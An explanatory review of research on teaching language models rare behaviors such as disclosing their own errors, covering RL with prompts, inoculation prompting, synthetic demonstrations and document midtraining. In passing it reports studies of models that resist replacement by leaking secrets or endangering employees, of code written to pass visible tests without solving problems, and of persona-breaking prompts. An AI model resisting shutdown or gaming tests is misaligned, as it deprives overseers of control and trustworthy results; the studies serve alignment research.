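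Training a 4-billion-parameter model in this way on 5,000 problems raised its average score on six benchmarks from 45.9% to 63.0%. Plain GRPO with the same amount of sampling raised it to 54.9%. When a stronger model wrote the prompts instead of the original model, the trained model averaged 58.5%, even though those prompts produced more correct solutions during the search. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from responses close to what it would write itself.

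One of their safeguards would make a rare behavior harder to train. Tokens that were far more likely with the prompt than without it sometimes made training collapse, so the researchers kept only tokens whose probability without the prompt, divided by their probability with it, was between 0.01 and 10. This helped the 8-billion-parameter model but had mixed effects on the smaller one. In the running example, the token that begins a disclosure might have a probability of 60% with the prompt and 0.01% without it. The ratio is about 0.0002, so the filter would remove the token that the model most needs to learn.

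Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, steered a model with the first few words of a response instead of an instruction. They used a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen3 family that reasoned at length even about simple factual questions. They took the opening tokens of a direct answer from a model that doesn't reason first, placed them at the start of the reasoning model's reasoning, and let it continue from there. Before any training, this raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 18.9% to 20.7% and cut the median response from 1,128 tokens to 477.

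They then used these openings in token-conditional reinforcement learning (ToCoRL). In the main experiment, half of the sampled responses began with a borrowed opening of about four tokens. They calculated one average reward across all responses to a question, and the update made the correct responses, including any borrowed openings, more likely given only the question.

The one-parameter policy shows why this could help with a rare behavior. Suppose every response with a borrowed opening discloses an error and almost no others do. The average reward is then about 0.5, and the expected slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under plain RL, the slope would be only 0.0001.

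| Training on factual questions | SimpleQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 80.5% |
| GRPO | 23.6% | 81.4% |
| GRPO with an added instruction | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| ToCoRL | 28.3% | 81.5% |

The added instruction to adapt the reasoning to the difficulty of the question shortened the model's reasoning at first but gradually lost its effect. The model trained with ToCoRL learned to begin with a direct answer and, on harder questions, to reconsider it several times. Openings from a 14-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as those from a 235-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the form of the opening mattered more than the knowledge in it.

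The evidence is weak for Mao and colleagues' claim that their method can produce behaviors beyond those in the training data. In a second experiment, a base model scored 24.2% on SimpleQA. Using SFT to teach it long reasoning lowered the score to 19.6%, and ToCoRL then raised it to 28.1%. Some of that gain may have come from restoring a habit that SFT had suppressed. They also measured accuracy and length, but not how often the model answered directly at the start.

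For disclosure, the borrowed opening could be "I need to correct something I said earlier." In a conversation without an error, this would lead the model to admit an error it hadn't made, so the reward would have to depend on whether the error was real.

### Why the developer has to remove the prompt

Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the evolved prompts in place for the update, instead of using them only to collect attempts. Average accuracy without a prompt was then 55.6%, compared with 65.2% when the prompts were removed before the update and 60.5% with plain GRPO. The model had learned to solve hard problems when it saw the prompt, but this didn't carry over well to the problems alone.

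Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. When training data contains an unwanted behavior, the developer adds a prompt that requests the behavior during training and removes the prompt afterward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in later tests without that prompt, though it still often wrote in capitals.

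Their explanation is that the prompt makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the running example, a disclosure has a probability of 0.01% without the instruction, which gives a loss of −log(0.0001), or 9.2 nats. With the instruction, the probability is 60% and the loss is 0.5 nats. The prompt already supplies most of what the model could have learned from the training example, and the rest may only teach it to follow the instruction more reliably.

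*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) found that prompts that drew out more of an unwanted behavior before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it when used in training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons. For a developer who wants to teach a behavior, the prompts that are best for collecting examples may therefore interfere most with learning if they stay in the training data.

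Surprise before training can't be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues also trained a Qwen base model on code that passed a visible test without solving the problem. None of their prompts made the model write such code before training, yet the prompts reduced how much of it the model learned to write. The exact wording mattered too. In a test of excessive agreement with users, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

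A prompt that requests one behavior can also make it harder to learn another. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which nearly every example showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as writing in French and writing in capitals. When every example had the same inoculation prompt, which requested the unwanted trait, the models showed less of the wanted trait as well. The researchers then took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, gave them varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted one, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. On average across six pairs of traits, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one. Repeating the same examples with the inoculation prompt helped less.

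A developer who deletes an instruction to disclose should therefore also vary the ordinary system prompts that remain. Otherwise the model may learn to disclose only in the context it saw during training.

Testing needs similar variety, because a behavior that seems confined to one prompt can reappear under others. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes tests with unrelated prompts, rephrased requests, direct negations, and harmless sentences that share a keyword with the training prompt. If a test's system prompt mentions honesty, for example, the model might disclose more often than it would without that prompt.

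### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used prompted responses to change a model's whole manner of speaking. It trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, loving and malicious ones, into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. Some questions came from a general dataset, and others were specific to the statements in the constitution. The student answered the same questions without the constitution. The student was then trained with DPO, with the teacher's responses as the chosen ones and its own as the rejected ones.

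This arrangement avoids some of the problems with DPO described earlier. The student wrote the rejected responses, so they are likely under it, and the chosen responses clearly differ from them. The researchers also added an SFT term to the loss.

In the next stage, each student wrote about its new character. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then trained the model on these 12,000 transcripts with SFT to teach it details of the character that the constitution left out.

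The trained models were compared with the original models given either a system prompt describing the persona or a steering vector. Each model answered 500 questions, then answered them again with added instructions meant to break the persona, such as an instruction to ignore any role-play. A separate classifier predicted the persona from each response. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models were the most robust on average, and training on self-written data made them more robust.

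In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its ordinary manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognized the intended persona in the second answer, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's responses more coherent than those from another method.

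| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized, DPO and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The self-written data clearly helped the model keep its persona despite an out-of-character start. A model trained to disclose errors would face a similar test in a long conversation where it had already ignored several.

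Each model also responded to prompts that had it choose between two traits from a list of about 150, and its choices gave a ranking of the traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

The chosen responses come from GLM and the rejected ones from the student, so they differ in vocabulary, formatting and general quality as well as character. These differences could explain part of the growing similarity between the three students and some of the gains in coherence. GLM 4.5 Air also judged coherence and may have favored writing like its own. The differences between the responses can't explain why the classifier could tell the 11 personas apart, since all of them had the same teacher. A comparison run could use GLM's answers without the constitution as the rejected responses, so that both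 responses in a pair came from the same model. Another could have the student write the chosen responses itself, as in context distillation.

The researchers report little effect on general abilities, except with the malicious persona, whose constitution called for misleading advice. Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model accepts common misconceptions, deserves more attention for work on honesty. Its score fell from 54.7% to about 47% with the loving persona and 48% with one devoted to human flourishing. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed much less with these two personas.

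The study doesn't report how often the original models showed each persona unprompted. Those models were probably seldom sarcastic or malicious unless asked, but a persona is easier to learn than disclosure because it can show in almost every sentence.

### Behaviors the model can't produce when asked

A prompt can be useful even if it produces the behavior only occasionally. If an instruction raised the rate of disclosure to just 1%, 100,000 responses would contain about 1,000 disclosures, and a reliable checker could pick them out. But if the rate stayed near one in a million, the same number of responses would probably contain none.

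Some models fail because they don't follow the instruction. Wichers and colleagues think this is why no prompt affected their Qwen base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Others refuse, as gpt-oss-20b did when Zeng and colleagues asked it for evil responses. In both cases, a better prompt or a borrowed opening might still bring out the behavior. Neither will help if the model can't recognize its error even when told to look for one.

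Using a stronger teacher, as Maiya and colleagues did, supplies the missing examples but doesn't necessarily make up for the student's lack of ability. If the teacher discloses an error that the student can't detect, training on that disclosure could teach the student how to word an admission without teaching it when to make one.

The limit can also apply to only some kinds of error. Suppose that, when asked, a model finds 90% of its arithmetic mistakes but only 5% of the cases in which it misread the user's instructions. If both kinds of error were equally common, the training set would contain 18 disclosures of arithmetic mistakes for every disclosure of a misreading. The trained model might disclose errors often overall but almost never mention a misreading. A developer should therefore measure the prompted rate separately for each kind of error before collecting training data.

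## Training on synthetic demonstrations

If no prompt gets a model to disclose its errors, a developer can train it on synthetic demonstrations of disclosure. Anthropic has trained Claude on demonstrations of an assistant declining unethical options, and other researchers have used demonstrations to make a model more averse to risk.

SFT can use a demonstration no matter how unlikely the model was to write it. For each token in the demonstration, the developer gives the model the earlier text and raises the probability of that token. The model therefore learns to continue and finish a disclosure even if it would almost never have started one.

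The demonstrations only need to make the behavior common enough to show up in RL's samples. In the one-parameter policy, SFT takes about 4.6 units of time to raise disclosure from 0.01% to 1%. One in 7 groups of 16 answers then contains a disclosure, instead of one in 625. From there, exact-gradient RL takes another 108 units to reach 50%, compared with about 10,017 without the demonstrations.

### Two small models and a number game

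In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations to find out why RL helps some models much more than others. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

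The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the models' attempts:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. Qwen's score rose sharply from about step 30, as its answers became longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama rarely showed any of the behaviors throughout training. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, showed them more often overall but still rarely backtracked. These figures are average counts per answer, not the share of answers that contain a behavior, so we can't compare Llama's base rate directly with that of the running example.

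Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the researchers next varied the behaviors within each model. They made seven sets of Countdown demonstrations for SFT before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five of them, with 1,000 training examples each, and was instructed to use only certain behaviors in each set. One set showed only backtracking, three combined it with one other behavior, and one showed all four. The other two sets were controls, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text as long as the reasoning in the set with all four behaviors.

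After SFT on the set with all four behaviors, RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level or higher. The other sets with backtracking also led to large gains. With the controls, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as with no demonstrations. Training on empty reasoning also made Qwen stop exploring the behaviors it already had.

In the models that had learned all four behaviors from demonstrations, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Either of the latter two persisted through RL when the demonstrations had paired it with backtracking alone.

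The researchers also made a version of the four-behavior set in which every solution was wrong. Llama trained on this version did just as well after RL. The demonstrations only had to teach it to search, because RL then reinforced the searches that ended in a right answer. Flawed demonstrations of disclosure might be equally harmless if the RL reward penalized false admissions.

### What the controls rule out

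The comparisons suggest that the demonstrations caused the difference in results, because the demonstrations changed while the model, the game and the RL stayed the same. The empty-reasoning control shows that practice with the puzzles and answer format was not enough, and the placeholder control shows that longer answers were not enough either. The set of wrong solutions shows that Llama didn't need correct answers to copy.

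However, neither control contained ordinary reasoning, so perhaps any sensible reasoning from Claude would have helped, even without backtracking. A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the four behaviors. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, and Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before RL. Llama matched Qwen-2.5-3B when it had trained on the documents with the behaviors, but improved little when it had trained on the others, even though they also contained mathematical reasoning.

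Only the instructions for rewriting the behavior-rich documents included an explicit request for the behaviors. The experiment therefore tested more than the filtering of existing text. It was partly another test of synthetic demonstrations, on more varied mathematics than Countdown.

All five of Claude's sets included backtracking, so the results don't show whether verification would have been enough without it. Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well, since a player can try combinations one after another and easily tell when one works. In a task without an easy check, backtracking might only make answers longer. The experiments used two models of 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a larger model would need the demonstrations.

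Later work used similar methods on other tasks. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) used search algorithms to write demonstrations with controlled amounts of backtracking for three tasks, and found that changing the amount reliably affected how much RL helped. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) applied the approach to models that search the web, sampling ten attempts per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and keeping only those that showed all four desired behaviors.

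### Preparing a model to learn from RL

*Behavior Injection*, by Cen and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why such preparation helps. They calculated how one step of GRPO on one problem changes the model's expected reward on others. For a small step, the change is proportional to

√(α(1 − α)) × E[A′(K₊ − K₋)].

Here α is the share of sampled answers that are correct. A′ is the advantage of an answer to another problem, and it is positive if that answer is correct. K₊ measures how much raising the probability of the correct samples also raises the probability of that answer, and K₋ does the same for the incorrect samples.

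The first factor is zero if all the samples are correct or all are wrong. With eight samples, it is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. The second factor is large when learning from one problem's successes and failures also helps with other problems. Demonstrations can increase both factors.

The test used synthetic arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. A program worked out the dependencies and added three behaviors to ordinary written solutions. The first was to do one operation at a time, writing 13 + 5 + 6 as 18 + 6 and then 24. The second was to gather the relevant facts before a calculation. The third was to start on a quantity that can't be calculated yet, notice this, and go back. The program always applied the first behavior, and added the other two with a probability of 10%.

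The table shows accuracy after SFT and then after RL. For each set of problems, the ordinary and enriched demonstrations were equal in number.

| Problems | Model | Ordinary demonstrations | With added behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
| iGSM | Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% |
| iGSM | Llama 3.2 1B | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |
| PromptBench | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% |
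| PromptBench | Llama 3.2 1B | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% |

On PromptBench, the added behaviors lowered accuracy before RL but led to much higher accuracy after it. A developer who chose between sets of demonstrations by testing the model right after SFT would have picked the worse set.

More data did not have the same effect. On iGSM, the researchers also quadrupled the ordinary data by shuffling the facts in each problem or reordering the steps of the solution. The better method brought the 1.5B Qwen model to 60.4%. Reordering the steps mostly increased the number of problems the model always solved, while adding the behaviors led to the most problems that it solved only some of the time.

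These results are accuracies, so they don't measure how rare the three behaviors were in the original models. The gains may also have more than one cause, because doing one operation at a time makes the arithmetic easier. Each behavior, when added alone, increased the gain from RL in the 1.5B Qwen model but barely increased it in Llama.

How often the optional behaviors appeared in the demonstrations made little difference, as long as they appeared at all. This may not hold for harder problems. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), problems with more possibilities to search need demonstrations with more backtracking.

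### Teaching a large model to say it doesn't know

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of SFT and RL in an open model with 501 billion parameters. The model rarely declined factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the developers wanted it to do so. They first ran SFT on a small set of responses generated by an earlier version of Beam. About two-thirds of the responses declined to answer, and the rest gave correct answers. The developers used an earlier Beam because a different model would have been able to answer different questions, and so would have declined different ones.

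The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earned a higher expected reward than declining only if the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. The developers discarded questions whose 16 sampled responses all earned the same reward.

During RL, the model made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on questions it knew the answers to stayed about the same. Before RL, when the model reasoned for longer about test questions it had declined after brief reasoning, it answered 41% of them incorrectly. After RL, that fell to 12%. But the company doesn't give an exact starting rate or describe a run without the demonstrations, so its results don't show that the demonstrations were necessary.

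Reflection AI also gives an equation for what RL does to a behavior after SFT. If π is the rate of the behavior and L its log-odds, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π).

Here g is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant the developers fitted on one run. Raising a behavior's rate from 0.01% to 5% before RL makes L grow about 475 times faster at first. If g is zero, RL leaves the behavior at the rate it had after SFT, and if g is negative, RL removes it. This could explain why RL kept only some of the behaviors Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama.

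A related equation for reward predicted the gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the best of several samples. A developer could estimate g for disclosure from a few dozen scored groups before a long run, if the model already discloses in some of them.

### Learning the format instead of the rule

A model can imitate demonstrations perfectly and still learn something narrower than the developer wanted. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box every answer, but it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects, such as gift advice.

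They then opened each training response with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer. With this addition, the model boxed 94.5% of its answers on other subjects. The rate was 97.4% when they trained the model on everything except the boxed answers, so the stated rule was enough to teach the behavior.

Stating the rule can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of answers on other subjects. They have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had less effect, with rates as low as 21.5%.

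If the demonstrations only show a model disclosing arithmetic mistakes, the model could likewise learn to disclose only those. A developer could add a sentence to each demonstration, such as "I tell users when I find a mistake in my earlier work." But a model that has learned this sentence may still not look for mistakes.

Varied demonstrations may also help. In a theoretical analysis, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) argues that models generalize better from larger SFT datasets because these cover more solution methods, including uncommon ones. Demonstrations of disclosure could similarly include errors found by redoing a calculation, running a test and rereading the user's request.

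### Text that the model would not have written

Training on another model's demonstrations can damage abilities unrelated to the behavior being taught. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following mostly held up, but some models became much worse at mathematics, especially on hard problems. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so weak teacher models can't fully explain the damage.

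The researchers tentatively conclude that the models had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. A small amount of training on a model's own earlier answers to ordinary questions usually restored most of its ability, so it had not forgotten the mathematics. Lists of numbers from another model were harder for the student to predict than chat answers but did much less harm, so surprising text alone was not enough to cause the damage.

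In another test, the researchers prompted models to talk like pirates, then trained them on the responses with the prompt removed. This had little effect on the models' performance, except on an instruction-following test that penalizes pirate talk. The text was off-policy, since the models wouldn't have produced it without the prompt, but they had still generated it themselves.

De la Fuente and Conmy found a tradeoff between preserving a model's abilities and teaching it a new trait. They used GPT-4.1's answers to teach Qwen3.5-4B either concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. Before training, either Qwen or a stronger model rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit. Qwen scored about 73% on the GPQA science questions before training. Its score fell to between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and to between 67% and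 69% after training on its own. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly than Qwen's did.

For disclosure, a stronger model could find the error and tell the student where it is. The student could then write the check and the admission in its own words. This would preserve more of the student's reasoning style, but the student still wouldn't have found the error itself.

### Limiting the loss of other abilities

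*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows each method's gain on the target task and its drop in average accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Target task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
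| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These models already succeeded at the tasks often enough for RL to work. For a rarer behavior, the results are a reason to use SFT sparingly and switch to RL once the behavior appears often enough.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*: forgetting depends on how far the model moves from the original on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. RL tends toward solutions close to the original model, while SFT can move arbitrarily far from it. When they compared four methods, those using on-policy data forgot less, whether or not they also trained on wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data, but in their experiments forgetting didn't always increase with KL divergence.

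If KL divergence is even a rough guide to damage, modest seeding should do less of it. Raising disclosure from 0.01% to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.26 nats, while raising it to 50% requires at least 3.9 nats. SFT may move the model much further than these minimums, because it also teaches the style of the demonstrations.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers that the models had written before training, and the models still lost a lot of accuracy on other tasks. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced this drop in accuracy. If the behavior is rare, the model can generate such answers only after a first round of training on demonstrations.

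*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower learning rate also substantially reduces the damage. Chen and colleagues found the same, but at the lower rate their models improved less on the target task. The smaller improvement matters less when SFT only needs to give RL some examples to reinforce.

De la Fuente and Conmy tried mixing demonstrations with Qwen3-32B's own ordinary answers. The demonstrations were about 10,000 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less self-interested. They measured misbehavior as the average rate of murder and data theft in simulated scenarios. Qwen3-32B already avoided these more than half the time, so the desired behavior wasn't rare.

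| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's demonstrations | 48% | 2–3% |
| Demonstrations written by Qwen | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's demonstrations mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's demonstrations, then Qwen's ordinary answers | 71% | 41% |

The mixture preserved nearly all of the model's ability and most of the improvement in behavior. About 3,000 ordinary answers were enough, but Qwen had to write them itself. When Claude Sonnet answered the same questions instead, the GPQA score was only 39%.

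The order of training mattered just as much. When the ordinary answers came after the demonstrations, the model regained both its ability and its misbehavior. The same problem appeared when the researchers continued training a publicly released model that had learned the philosophy from demonstrations alone. At its worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement in behavior. A second released model, which had trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy before the demonstrations, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

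## Training on documents that describe the behavior

In synthetic document training, the model reads documents about an assistant that discloses its errors. For example, a news article might describe an AI assistant that found a mistake in a tax return it had prepared the day before and told the client. The model learns to predict each word of the article, as in pretraining. Unlike a demonstration, which contains the disclosure itself, the article gives the model no reply to imitate.

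Training on documents that describe a behavior can work because a chat model writes its replies by predicting what an assistant would write. If many of its training documents describe assistants as reporting their mistakes, the model becomes more likely to report mistakes when it writes as an assistant. The developer doesn't need any examples of the model reporting a mistake, but the model has to apply the description to itself.

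In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents work better when they attribute the behavior to AI. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 5,400 documents in favor of animal welfare. One set attributed concern for animals to AI assistants, and the other didn't mention AI. The copy trained on the documents about AI assistants showed noticeably more concern for animals in its answers.

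### From a specification to a corpus

Developers start from a written specification of the behavior. It can be a short list of traits or a long document like Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote and taught partly through documents and stories. If the behavior is disclosing its own mistakes, the specification might state that the assistant rechecks its work and reports any error it finds, because the user may already be relying on the answer.

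Language models then turn the specification into thousands of texts. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, split a set of rules into topics and spread them across 36 subject areas and 68 document types, such as audit reports, meeting minutes and textbook chapters. One model planned the title, audience and content of each document. Another wrote a draft, criticized it and rewrote it. The planning model then checked, among other things, that the document stated the rule correctly and read naturally on its own. About 80% of the documents passed. The researchers mixed those that passed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text to preserve the trained model's general abilities.

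Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a similar process to teach positive traits to Gemini 3 Flash. They recommend deciding in advance which trait a document will show, what the assistant will do, and how the reader will learn the assistant's reasons. They also warn that if every document puts the assistant in a situation that calls for the trait, the model may learn to show it in every situation. A corpus about disclosure should therefore include documents in which the assistant rechecks its work, finds it correct and hands it over without apologizing. The team did not test each recommendation separately.

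Developers usually train models on the documents between pretraining and chat training, at a stage called midtraining. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks without good results, and their models often lost general abilities. They suspect it helped to start from a model with no chat training, because training a chat model on documents can erase some of what it learned in chat training.

### Model spec midtraining

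Demonstrations often fit more than one explanation, and documents can influence which one the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. This preference fits a general liking for either affordable things or American ones.

Before the fine-tuning, one copy of the model trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same cheese chats. When asked about other subjects, such as art and transportation, the first copy preferred the more affordable items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that trained on the documents but not the chats showed these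 values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, which is harmful behavior by a model working on a task with tools. In their tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgment, and drew on the same Buddhist philosophy of impermanence as De la Fuente and Conmy's demonstrations. Li and colleagues' demonstrations were short conversations without tools.

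| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues retested the released models from the last row, they measured 3% and 11%, so the main result holds. But the original models already avoided harmful actions in 32% and 46% of cases, so the documents strengthened a behavior that was already common.

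With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, however, demonstrations with reasoning worked about as well without the documents when there were enough demonstrations.

To find out what a specification should contain, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The explanations were better than the detailed rules at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. A specification for disclosure should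 probably also explain why users need to hear about errors.

### What in the documents has the effect

The documents might work by describing good behavior, showing examples of it, or making the subject more prominent. The evidence so far suggests all three contribute.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model itself. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. When these documents described good choices and made up about 1% of the training text, the models' share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On scenarios for which they had generated no documents, it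 fell from 40% to 6%.

Chat training did not remove the difference. Afterward, when a system prompt told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose badly in 9% of cases and the ordinary model in 34%. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before the chat stage worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

A model that picked at random would choose the good action half the time, so this action wasn't rare for the original models. The test is also close to the training text, because choosing the better of two written options is much like predicting how one of the documents would end. The models were too weak for tests with tools or long tasks.

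OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through extensive RL training for reasoning. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In most chat tests, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and behavior was as good as or better than with no documents. In tests with tools, the three copies were about equal on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in them behave well.

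Baines and colleagues studied the role of examples using an invented job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that, for example, favors the crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers trained the model first on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on demonstrations in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. They then tested it on cases in which the charter favored a more expensive crew.

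Normally, about half of the documents worked through a specific case. Training Gemma 3 12B on this mix raised the share of its choices that followed the charter from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the specific cases with general descriptions of the same total length, the share rose only to 37%. About two-thirds of the effect therefore depended on the specific cases, though none of them was written as a chat. For teaching disclosure, this result favors an article that recounts how an assistant found and reported a particular error over one that only praises assistants for their candor.

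### Rules that started near zero

Baines and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the behavior really was absent at first. They invented a programming language called Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and wrote documents about it, such as tutorials, forum posts and company emails. One rule changes the meaning of a negative list index. Models that had not been trained on the documents almost never followed any of the rules when asked to write Python 4.

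The researchers then demonstrated only four of the rules with sample programs. The table shows how often the models followed the other four when a question called for them.

| Model | No documents | Documents only | After 256 training examples | After 1,024 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 0.4% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

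The second column is the best evidence in this section that documents can teach a model a behavior it never shows. Before any demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air followed the rule about negative indexes in 93% of the relevant questions with the documents and 0.8% without them. If documents had a similar effect on disclosure, RL would have many successes to reinforce.

However, tutorials about a programming language usually contain code, so the models had probably seen the rules in use. The questions also named Python 4, which indicated which rules applied, but a model that has made an error gets no such reminder. The larger models in the table were also trained on more documents. When all three were trained on the same amount, their rates before demonstrations were between 39% and 49% and did not rise steadily with size.

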